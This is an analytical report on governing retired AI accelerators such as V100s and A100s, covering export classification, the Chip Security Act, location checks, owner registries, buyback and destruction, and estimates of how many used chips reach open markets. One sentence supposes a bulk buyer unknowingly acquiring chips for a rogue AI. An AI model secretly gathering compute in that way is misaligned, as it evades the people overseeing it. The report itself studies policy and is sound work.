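In December 2026, US law restricted where someone could send a used A100, but not who could buy one inside the United States. It barely restricted the V100. Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips, and researchers had proposed registries that would track chips from owner to owner. Most of these plans are meant to stop smuggling or very large training runs, so they often fit retired chips poorly.

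### How export rules classify a used chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

| Chip | Speed × bits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 |
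| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 |

If a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts. The A100's 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second give the same score, 4,992.

An October 2023 BIS rule controls data center chips that score 4,800 or more, under category 3A090. The A100 exceeds that threshold by only 4%. BIS has revised its chip rules several times since, so exporters need to check the current threshold. The chip bills before Congress in 2026 still relied on 3A090.

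The 2023 rule also covers some slower chips that have high performance for their area. The V100 measures 815 square millimeters and has about 2.5 performance points per square millimeter. The rule does not cover it, because a chip with its total performance score would need at least 3.2 points per square millimeter.

BIS scores each chip separately, and a server counts as controlled if it contains a controlled chip. A single used A100 may therefore need an export license, while a shipment of 128 V100s, enough to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory, usually does not. Exporting V100s to embargoed countries such as Iran, or to some military buyers, still requires a license.

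A chip's export classification does not depend on its age or condition. Under the 2023 rule, a dealer needs a license to send a used A100 to China, Russia or several dozen other countries, or to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chip is going. The controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user within a controlled country. An A100 that left the United States legally in 2021 may therefore need a license when its owner resells it, and a small foreign dealer may well not know this.

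A sale inside the United States needs no export license because it is not an export, and the seller has no general duty to report it to BIS. Core 4 Solutions could have sold its 9,600 A100s to any American buyer without telling the bureau. A seller who knows the buyer plans to smuggle the chips breaks the law, so a careful dealer has a reason to ask where they are going. The export rules give the dealer much less reason to ask what an American buyer will run on the chips.

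BIS has gone further with rented chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Overseas data centers now need a license to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, equal to about 2,400 A100s. An American buying that many A100s in the United States would not need a license.

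### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop people smuggling AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the vote came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

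On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The act therefore had a good chance of becoming law, but was not law yet. The other two bills concern Blackwell-class chips and chipmaking equipment, and would do little about retired A100s.

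In June, Representative Huizenga offered a version of the act for the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final wording may differ. This version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every data center product in category 3A090 that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a periodic audit, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check by software.

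The text makes no exception for used hardware. An American dealer who exported a used A100 would need a mechanism for it, and so would a foreign company that sold one to another firm in the same country. A chip that stayed with its owner abroad would not need one, but Commerce could verify the ownership and location of any covered chip "that has been exported", which might include chips that left the United States years ago.

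The act expressly excludes chips in the United States from these requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, described its aim by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". V100s abroad would also be exempt unless Commerce decided that they were "substantially similar" to controlled chips, which seems unlikely.

The most useful part of Huizenga's text for tracing retired chips would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require sellers and distributors to supply the information. Commerce might never use this power.

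In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman has no legal training and was reading the committee's March version, but the June text also leaves the record optional. Rehman also objects that the audits are only "periodic". A company that knows when the inspectors are coming has time to move things before they arrive.

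Companies allowed to meet the requirement with a statement alone would have to keep secure control of their chips through operation, repair and disposal. An American hyperscaler with A100s in Singapore could probably do that until it sold them. The buyer might be a small dealer that could not use a statement and would have to arrange an audit or a software check for chips worth perhaps $2,500 each. Some operators might find it easier to bring old chips back to the United States and sell them there, where the act would not apply.

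Another bill would help enforce export law by rewarding and legally protecting people who report violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, and sent it to the House. It could encourage a warehouse worker to report a pallet of used A100s with false papers, but the worker would have nothing to report if the chips were sold legally to an American buyer.

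The Trump administration has not asked for tighter rules on old chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips going to China needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### How location checks work

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that only it should hold, and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most:

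distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 km away and can't be in China. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as the chip's key is secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the key the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore and have that computer answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

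Nvidia already has a similar software tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Even if all 100,000 GPUs were B200s, they would make up only about 1.5% of Epoch AI's January estimate of the world's AI computing capacity.

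The announcement weakened an objection from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members. In March 2026 the association called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's own staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't confirm Foster's account, but it has since promised to do much of what the association said might be infeasible.

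Tracking retired chips this way is much harder. The V100 has no built-in way to prove its identity to a distant server. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU designed for confidential computing, which relies on a key that Nvidia puts in the chip at the factory. Software can report an A100's serial number, but without a well-protected key, a determined owner could fake the report. Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks, so the law would not force anyone to add a secure processor to an old card.

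Fleet Intelligence also depends on the owner's cooperation. It runs on the server, and someone who buys a used server will usually install a fresh operating system. If the new owner never installs the tool, Nvidia stops receiving data from the chip and can't tell a resold A100 from one sent to a recycler. As of December 1, Nvidia had not said whether the foreign neoclouds must enroll equipment they already own, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), which adds that the tool is neither a GPS device nor a remote off switch.

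Even a perfect location check would not show who owns a chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but if a university in Chicago sold eight A100s to a stranger across town, the check would give the same result before and after the sale.

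Low accuracy helps protect privacy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that these location checks don't enable government surveillance. That seems right for a neocloud with a warehouse full of GPUs, since its address is already known. A hobbyist with an A100 at home might reasonably disagree, because the chip would regularly report which city it is in. The fairest solution is probably to exempt very small owners, although a larger owner could then avoid the checks by posing as several small ones.

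### Registries of chip owners

A registry would record who holds a chip, which a location check can't do. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed an early version in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), as part of a system that would let governments confirm that nobody was secretly training a large model. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and developers would keep records that explained those snapshots. A developer could evade the system by using chips that inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit included a directory of chip owners.

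The directory would cover specialized data center chips but not consumer devices. Chips would be added at the few factories that make them, and each entry would be updated when the chip changed owners. Inspectors would visit owners to check that a random sample of their listed chips was there.

Random checks work well against the kind of cheating that worried Shavit. Suppose a company has registered 9,600 A100s and has secretly sold 96 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

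1 − (1 − 300 / 9,600)^96 ≈ 95%

But if the company has sold only eight chips, enough to run one copy of Kimi K2.6, the same inspection has a 22% chance of detecting it. To reach 95%, the inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips, almost a third of the total. They could do that if the servers reported serial numbers automatically and the reports were hard to fake. Checking that many by walking along the racks would be slow and expensive.

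The directory would be weakest at covering chips sold before it opened. Factories can't register a V100 that they shipped in 2018, so someone would have to persuade its current owner to register it. Nvidia might persuade A100 owners by offering a warranty to those who register, since most buyers of used chips lack one. For a V100 worth $60, hardly any offer would justify the paperwork for either side.

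*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a plan that includes a global chip registry, a chain of custody, identity checks on buyers and location checks after the sale. Applied to a retired A100, the chain of custody would mean that the seller and the buyer both recorded each handover, so auditors could find missing entries by comparing the two records. Authorities could seize unregistered chips or fine whoever held them.

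Al Ramiah and colleagues aim to prevent dangerous training runs, and the thresholds they discuss reflect that. They give a cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations per second as an example of a figure common in regulatory proposals. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100s, and the 9,600 in the eBay listing have only 3% of it. The paper also mentions a limit of 10²⁵ operations for a whole training run, which the same 9,600 A100s could pass in a little over four months at 30% of peak speed. A regulator who used only the speed threshold would therefore ignore a second-hand cluster that could exceed the training-run limit.

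Scher and Thiergart, whose survey supplied most of the mechanisms in the pause-button plan, also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, whereas secret sites may be hard to find and developers are getting better at training one model across several locations. For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart would begin with owners' declarations. Inspectors would then visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately and would work for both old and new chips, but only at sites that inspectors know about.

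The survey also describes a secure processor that could sit beside an existing chip, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to chips already in use. Installing it would still require physical access to each chip. In a hyperscaler's data center, this would take a lot of work but could be done systematically. Once the chips have passed through an ITAD firm and 20 brokers, reaching most of them is probably impossible.

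The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to move any group of connected AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities under international monitoring. The treaty covers existing chips, so a used cluster above that threshold would have to move even if its owner had bought it years earlier. Inspections, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections would help expose cheating.

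MIRI's limit works out to about 50 A100s or 126 V100s. The DumpsterCluster, with 128 V100s, would exceed it by two. Someone with 48 A100s with 80 GB of memory each could run six copies of Kimi K2.6 without declaring anything. That may be acceptable in a treaty meant mainly to stop the training of more capable models, but it would leave a serious gap if the models that people could already download were dangerous enough.

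A registry strict enough to close that gap would have to include anyone who owns a few data center GPUs. Many of these owners would be university groups and small companies, which find used chips attractive because they are cheap. Registering a chip need not cost much more than registering a car, but both thieves and officials would be tempted to misuse a list of everyone who owns valuable hardware. Restricting access to police with a court order would reduce misuse by officials. Enforcement is a harder problem because the owners most worth finding are the least likely to register.

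### Lighter measures when a chip retires

An operator's sale of its retired chips is a better time to collect information about them than any later point, because the chips are still together and the operator knows their serial numbers. A country could impose reporting requirements on this sale without a treaty or new hardware.

For example, an operator that sells 1,000 A100s (40 GB) to 20 brokers at $2,500 each would receive $2.5 million. The table uses assumed costs of $5 to scan and report each chip and $500 to check each buyer. Both are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the comparison.

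| Measure | Cost for this sale | What it covers | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number reports | $5,000 | First sale, and later ones if large dealers also report | Large operators and dealers |
| Buyer checks | $10,000 | Bulk sales only | The same firms |
| Manufacturer buyback | $2.5 million, partly recoverable | Chips whose owners accept the offer | Nvidia and a few other chip companies |
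| Supervised destruction | $2.5 million plus shredding | Every chip that enters the process | Owners and certified recyclers |

#### Serial-number reports

Reporting takes little work because operators and many ITAD firms already have the chips' serial numbers. The seller would send a government office a list of those numbers with the buyer's name and the date. If the police later seized one of the chips, or learned that a batch had reached a dangerous user, they would know which broker to ask first. Brokers would also have to report their own bulk sales, or the record would end with the first buyer.

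The United States traces guns in a similar way. Federal law does not allow a national register of gun owners, so when police recover a gun, officials take its serial number to the manufacturer, then the wholesaler, then the shop, relying on records that licensed dealers must keep. The trail normally ends with the first private buyer, and a trail for chips would probably end there too. It would still provide far more information than exists now, and owners would remain free to sell to whomever they like.

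#### Buyer checks for bulk lots

Rules could also require sellers to confirm who a bulk buyer is and where the chips will run. Microsoft already vets the firms that bid for its old hardware, and Stoa verifies everyone who trades on its exchange. Nvidia goes further with new chips. Faisal cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must now give Nvidia lists of their own customers before they get any GPUs. Nvidia can demand this because the chips are scarce. A dealer in old V100s has much less power over its customers, and would ask such questions only if its competitors had to ask them too.

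A buyer could avoid the checks by placing several small orders, so the choice of threshold matters. Computing speed is a poor basis for it. Export rules apply to each chip separately and allow all V100s, although 40 of them can hold the same model as eight A100s. A threshold based on the total memory in a sale would treat the two lots alike, since each has 640 GB. Set at 500 GB, for example, it would require checks on both lots but not on a student who buys one or two cards.

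Cao and colleagues would have had to pass such a check to buy their 128 V100s. A $500 fee would have added about 2% to the $25,600 they spent on the GPUs, an increase a university can afford. Delay might be a bigger problem than the fee, particularly for foreign researchers if nervous dealers started refusing them. A rule could reduce that risk by listing the documents a dealer has to see and protecting dealers who have seen them.

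The check would mostly deter people who can't present a convincing company. A patient buyer with a real business would pass, including one unknowingly working for a rogue AI. The seller's record of that buyer would then be more useful than the check.

#### Manufacturer buyback

If Nvidia bought back old accelerators, investigators would have to deal with only a few companies. Nvidia could use the chips as spares, rent them out or scrap them. Microsoft already sells surplus parts to their original manufacturers, and public laboratories sometimes trade in an old supercomputer for a new one.

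The difficulty is the price, because an owner will sell to Nvidia only if it pays at least as much as brokers do. A million A100s at $2,500 each would cost $2.5 billion, but buying that many would push up the market price, so the last ones would cost much more than the first. V100s are far cheaper. At the bulk price of $60 each, Nvidia could have bought all 45,000 from the Summit and Sierra supercomputers for $2.7 million.

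Nvidia can't use its patents to forbid resale, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company's patent rights over a product end when it sells the product. A contract can still bind the first buyer. Faisal writes that Nvidia can already take back newly allocated chips if a neocloud's data center falls behind schedule. A contract could also give Nvidia the first chance to buy chips when the owner retires them. That right wouldn't cover chips Nvidia has already sold. It would also let Nvidia shrink the supply of cheap alternatives to its own new products. Competition authorities might object to this, and it would hurt small firms and universities most.

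#### Supervised destruction

Destruction is the only one of these measures that needs no cooperation from later owners, because a shredded chip no longer has to be tracked. To make destruction reliable, an inspector would compare the modules' serial numbers with the operator's list and then watch the modules go into the shredder. Without the comparison, a recycler could shred dead chips and sell the working ones.

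For most chips, forcing private owners to destroy them would be hard to justify. The government would probably have to pay compensation for a working A100, and someone who might have used it for medical research or a small business would have to rent or buy something else.

Running an old V100 for a month can cause more carbon emissions than making a new chip, and scrapping a V100 can reduce emissions if its work moves to a newer chip. This weakens the environmental objection to scrapping old chips. Recyclers could still save the server's memory, drives and power supplies, which nobody needs to track.

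Public laboratories could adopt supervised destruction most easily, since the government owns the chips and needs nobody's permission. Destroying the V100s from a machine like Summit would forfeit about $1.7 million in resale value at the bulk price, which is very little compared with the cost of the supercomputer. Giving the chips to universities might do more good if the laboratory kept a record of who received them.

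#### Sellers who move abroad

Any of these duties could push trade to countries without them. Marketplaces and brokers can move easily, and V100s can leave the United States with few restrictions. The duty should therefore fall on the data center's operator when the chips leave the building, whoever buys them, because the data center can't move. A foreign broker would then appear in the first report like any other buyer. If that broker resold the chips abroad without reporting, the American record would end with the broker's purchase, and investigators would need help from the broker's government.

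## How many retired accelerators will reach open markets

By the end of 2028, about 310,000 used Nvidia accelerators may have reached open markets, with the combined computing power of 97,000 H100s. By the end of 2030, the total may be about 890,000 chips, or 620,000 H100-equivalents. No company or agency publishes this number, so these are middle estimates from a calculation that rests largely on assumptions. With every assumption set to its low or high end, the 2030 total ranges from 24,000 to 4 million H100-equivalents.

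### The formula

For each generation of chips, the number that reach open markets by a given year is:

chips sold × share retired × share not reused internally × share working and not destroyed × share sold on open markets

Each share applies only to the chips left after the previous step. A chip counts as retired when it stops doing the work its owner bought it for. The formula counts each chip once, however many brokers resell it. A chip that Microsoft auctions to a vetted firm also counts as reaching the open market if that firm then sells it to anyone who asks.

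### How many chips were sold

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by quarter from the start of 2022 to October 2025. It starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, a combined total within 3% of Huang's.

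The data leave out the V100 and the first A100s, the chips most likely to be on sale already. Nvidia's revenue allows a rough guess of how many it sold. Its data center business took in about $17 billion in the two fiscal years that ended in January 2022. If three quarters of that came from computing hardware, as in the following year, and A100s at $12,000 each made up 55% of the hardware revenue, Nvidia sold about 600,000 A100s. In the three fiscal years before that, the business took in almost $8 billion. If half of that came from V100s at $8,000 each, Nvidia sold about 500,000 V100s.

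| Chip | Sold by October 2025 | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 500,000 | 65,000 | Assumption |
| A100 | 1.5 million | 480,000 | Epoch AI for 2022 and 2023, assumption before |
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million | Epoch AI |
| B200 and B300 | 2.5 million | 5.8 million | Epoch AI |
| *Left out:* | | | |
| A800, H800 and H20 | 1.7 million | 380,000 | Epoch AI |
| Google's TPUs | 5.7 million | 3.1 million | Epoch AI |
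| Amazon's Trainium2 | 1.4 million | 920,000 | Amazon's own count |

The calculation leaves out the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China under American export rules. Some will surely be resold in China, but few are likely to reach buyers elsewhere. The calculation also leaves out TPUs and Trainium chips because they have no regular second-hand trade. Finally, it leaves out chips sold after October 2025. These would be at most about five years old at the end of 2030, so the omission should matter only if owners retire them early.

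Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. It expects retirements to have little effect on the world's stock, because sales are growing so fast. This approach is reasonable for measuring the stock, but it means even the best public data on these chips don't track them after the first sale.

### The assumed shares

Every number in this table is an assumption.

| | Low | Middle | High |
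|---|---|---|---|
| Age at which owners retire chips | 7 to 11 years | 5 to 9 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Not reused internally | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| Working and not destroyed | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Sold on open markets | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Sold on open markets, Blackwell only | 12.5% | 25% | 40% |

**Retirement age.** The calculation spreads retirements evenly over each range of ages. It uses mid-2021 as the purchase date for the early A100s, mid-2018 for the V100s, and the middle of the year for each other year's chips. An A100 bought in mid-2022 will be 6.5 years old at the end of 2028. In the middle case, where chips are retired at five to nine years old, the chance that it will have been retired by then is (6.5 − 5) / 4, or 37.5%. This range fits the few known dates. Azure began closing its V100 service eight years after the chip's release, and the owner of the A100s listed on eBay in October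 2026 seems to have retired them after about five years.

**Internal reuse.** According to Epoch AI, the five largest American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. If these companies part with 35% of their retired chips and other owners part with 85%, the average is 60%. In the low case, the shares are 10% and 70%, and in the high case they are 75% and 95%.

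**Working chips.** At a failure rate of 1% a year, about 93% of chips still work after seven years. The middle figure of 80% is lower because it also excludes chips that owners shred, damage during removal or can't match with a suitable board.

Chips that don't reach open markets go back to manufacturers, or to other operators that buy directly from the owner and keep them. The open-market share has the least evidence behind it because such deals are private. It is half as large for Blackwell because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks that few buyers can use.

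### Three cases for 2028 and 2030

The retirement ages give these shares of each generation retired by the end of the year:

| Case | V100 | A100 | H100 and H200 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, low | 88% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2028, middle | 100% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| 2028, high | 100% | 89% | 39% | 14% |
| 2030, low | 100% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| 2030, middle | 100% | 89% | 39% | 14% |
| 2030, high | 100% | 100% | 86% | 64% |

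For the A100 in the middle case for 2028, the full calculation is:

1.5 million × 0.44 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 160,000

The next table gives the results for all generations. The totals are cumulative, so they include chips already on the market in 2026.

| Case | V100 | A100 | H100 and H200 | Blackwell | All chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, low | 26,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 31,000 | 5,000 |
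| 2028, middle | 120,000 | 160,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 310,000 | 97,000 |
| 2028, high | 320,000 | 860,000 | 1.1 million | 120,000 | 2.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 2030, low | 30,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 77,000 | 24,000 |
| 2030, middle | 120,000 | 320,000 | 400,000 | 44,000 | 890,000 | 620,000 |
| 2030, high | 320,000 | 970,000 | 2.4 million | 530,000 | 4.2 million | 4.0 million |

The middle case amounts to the computing power of about 32 clusters like the one on eBay (3,000 H100-equivalents each) by the end of 2028 and a little over 200 by the end of 2030.

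If half of the 160,000 A100s in the middle case for 2028 have 80 GB of memory and half have 40 GB, together they could hold about 15,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

The three cases can be partly checked against what was visible in 2026. The middle case implies that owners had retired about 75,000 A100s by the end of that year, and that about 18,000 had reached open markets. The eBay listing alone offered more than half that number, so the estimate is plausible. In the low case, no A100 retires before mid-2028, which the listing already disproves. In the high case, owners retire 44% of all A100s by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the AWS chief's statement in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. The high totals are still possible, but only if retirements speed up sharply from 2027.

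### The assumption that matters most

The retirement age affects the result far more than any other assumption. This table starts from the middle case for 2030, which is 620,000 H100-equivalents, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | At its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement age | 97,000 | 1.5 million |
| Sold on open markets | 310,000 | 1.0 million |
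| Not reused internally | 420,000 | 880,000 |
| Working and not destroyed | 470,000 | 740,000 |

If owners keep their chips two years longer than in the middle case, the total for 2030 falls by more than 80%. Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024 alone, and in the middle case their owners start retiring them in mid-2029. A small change in timing can therefore determine whether those chips are retired before or after the end of 2030.

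The number of chips sold is much better known. Epoch AI says most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Nvidia's totals support its figures for Hopper and Blackwell. Better sales data would therefore hardly narrow the estimate, but a few large operators could narrow it a great deal by publishing the ages of their chips.

### Meta's fleet

In November 2026, Rajgopal published a reconstruction of Meta's fleet from public data to see how much an outsider could learn about the ages of its chips. Meta was the easiest choice because its accounts are simpler to read, as it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, and because it has said more about its chip counts than its rivals. Rajgopal put all the assumptions in a public spreadsheet and argued in a shorter version for Forbes that Meta should publish a table of its fleet that investors can audit.

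The reconstruction is meant to help investors answer three separate questions: whether Meta spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep its position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Rajgopal warns against answering one with evidence about another. For example, replacing chips quickly doesn't prove that the old ones lost their value. For the same reason, heavy spending on new chips doesn't prove that a company is getting rid of its old ones.

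The table applies the same approach, with the middle retirement ages, to three purchases that Meta has described publicly. *Reimagining Our Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Janardhan, 2023) described a research supercomputer with 16,000 A100 GPUs. In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. The table assumes that Meta bought 150,000 of them in 2023 and the rest in 2024. Its figures are not Rajgopal's.

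| Purchase | Assumed date | Age at the end of 2030 | Retired by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 A100s | Mid-2022 | 8.5 years | 14,000 |
| 150,000 H100s | Mid-2023 | 7.5 years | 94,000 |
| 200,000 H100s | Mid-2024 | 6.5 years | 75,000 |

Meta would retire about 169,000 H100s by the end of 2030. If it handled them like the average owner in the middle case, about 40,000 would reach open markets, and together they would have 13 times the computing power of the eBay listing. But Rajgopal says Meta never sells its chips, in which case none would reach open markets.

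Depreciation schedules don't determine when chips are retired either. On Meta's 5.5-year schedule, H100s from mid-2023 will be fully depreciated at the end of 2028, but Meta can keep using them for as long as it likes.

### The case for a flood

Operators have bought far more chips since 2023 than in earlier years. Nvidia sold 1.5 million A100s in about four years, and 3.6 million H100s and H200s in just over two years, through the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Even if owners resell the same small share of each generation, the computing power on the used market will grow many times over.

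*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of new chips has doubled every 1.43 years, which makes a new chip about 11 times as fast as a five-year-old one. Memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so they have not quite tripled over five years. Since memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does, an old chip loses its usefulness for running models more slowly than it falls behind in speed.

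Limited power gives operators a reason to remove chips that still work. At 700 watts each, the 4.3 million H100s and H200s draw up to 3 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Operators could therefore free up to about 6 gigawatts by retiring all these chips, without waiting for a utility to add capacity.

Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that the economic life of AI hardware is about three years. In that analysis, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But the loss includes depreciation and the cost of capital, which the owner can't recover by switching the chip off.

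Cao and colleagues make the boldest claim about volume, that "millions of second-hand GPUs" enter the market with each product cycle. They infer this from a figure of more than 3 million data center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, assuming that operators phase out many of them after about three years. Epoch AI counts only about 1.3 million of Nvidia's main AI chips sold that year, including the versions for China, so the larger figure probably includes many weaker GPUs. The three-year assumption also failed its first test, because customers were renewing their contracts in 2026, when H100s from 2023 turned three. Millions of used chips are possible by 2030, but only in something like the high case.

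### Why most chips may stay where they are

Demand for inference has kept old chips in service, as Ma also reported in late 2025 (*What happens to old AI chips?*). CoreWeave has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Mentions in research papers suggest that the V100 is leaving service but the A100 is not. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) found that the number of papers mentioning the V100 fell 34% in a year, while the number mentioning the A100 rose 0.4%. Papers appear months after the work they describe, and researchers are a small part of the market, but the difference is large.

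Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have the most internal uses for old chips and the most practice at reusing hardware. Neoclouds have fewer uses for old chips but often need a lender's permission to sell them.

In-house chips keep a large amount of computing power out of the resale market. TPUs and Trainium2 chips together come to about 4 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as all the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold outside China. Epoch AI estimates that Google has roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and almost four fifths of that is in TPUs. Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips of their own, so their fleets could add more to the supply of used Nvidia hardware. Google began selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026, so some may eventually reach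 the resale market, but those chips are unlikely to retire in large numbers before 2030.

### Whether there are enough buyers

When critics say AI chips lose their value within a few years, Nvidia points to the second-hand market. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at the university, argues that this market is too small to support the prices the industry needs. He lists three conditions for a healthy market and thinks none of them holds.

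Open markets could absorb the supply of retired chips only if there were enough buyers. Nvidia's data center revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, while the market for older chips was much smaller and hadn't grown with it. Most companies that use AI rent it from a hyperscaler and have no use for their own chips.

New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for each group of buyers to take up the previous generation first. Kshirsagar compares Nvidia with Tesla, whose used cars lost 25% to 30% of their value a year when it cut the prices of new ones. Nvidia hasn't cut its prices, but a better chip every 12 to 18 months has a similar effect, particularly where power is limited.

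Finally, rents would have to show strong demand for old chips. In December 2025, H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that rents had collapsed to the cost of operating the chips plus a small margin. He added that a used chip needs power, cooling, a network and skilled staff. The companies that have all of these are largely the ones with old chips to sell.

The evidence from rents has proved the weakest. One-year H100 rents were already recovering from their October 2025 low, and by March 2026 they had risen 38%. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, and an H100 perhaps $0.70 if its costs rise with its power draw, so even in December both were renting for at least three times their running costs. Kshirsagar also cites a figure that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient, but by rated 16-bit speed per watt, a B200 is only 1.6 times as efficient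 as an H100. The larger figure probably describes whole racks running inference with lower-precision numbers, which not every customer needs.

The recovery in rents shows demand for chips already installed in a working data center, not necessarily for loose chips, and it encourages owners to keep their chips installed. Few A100s and H100s have gone on sale, so the used market hasn't yet had to absorb a large supply. If owners start selling because rents fall, the chips will reach the market when buyers have the least use for them.

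Buyers could probably absorb the chips in the middle case, which adds about 290,000 a year between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. At an assumed $5,000 each, they would cost about $1.5 billion a year, little more than 1% of the Nvidia revenue that Kshirsagar cites. Power limits buyers more than money does. All the chips in the middle case for 2030 would draw about 0.5 gigawatts, or 1 gigawatt with cooling and other equipment, which many small data centers and server rooms could supply together. The high case would need more than 5 gigawatts. Buyers outside the large data centers could hardly find that much, so many of those chips would probably go to other large operators or to recyclers.

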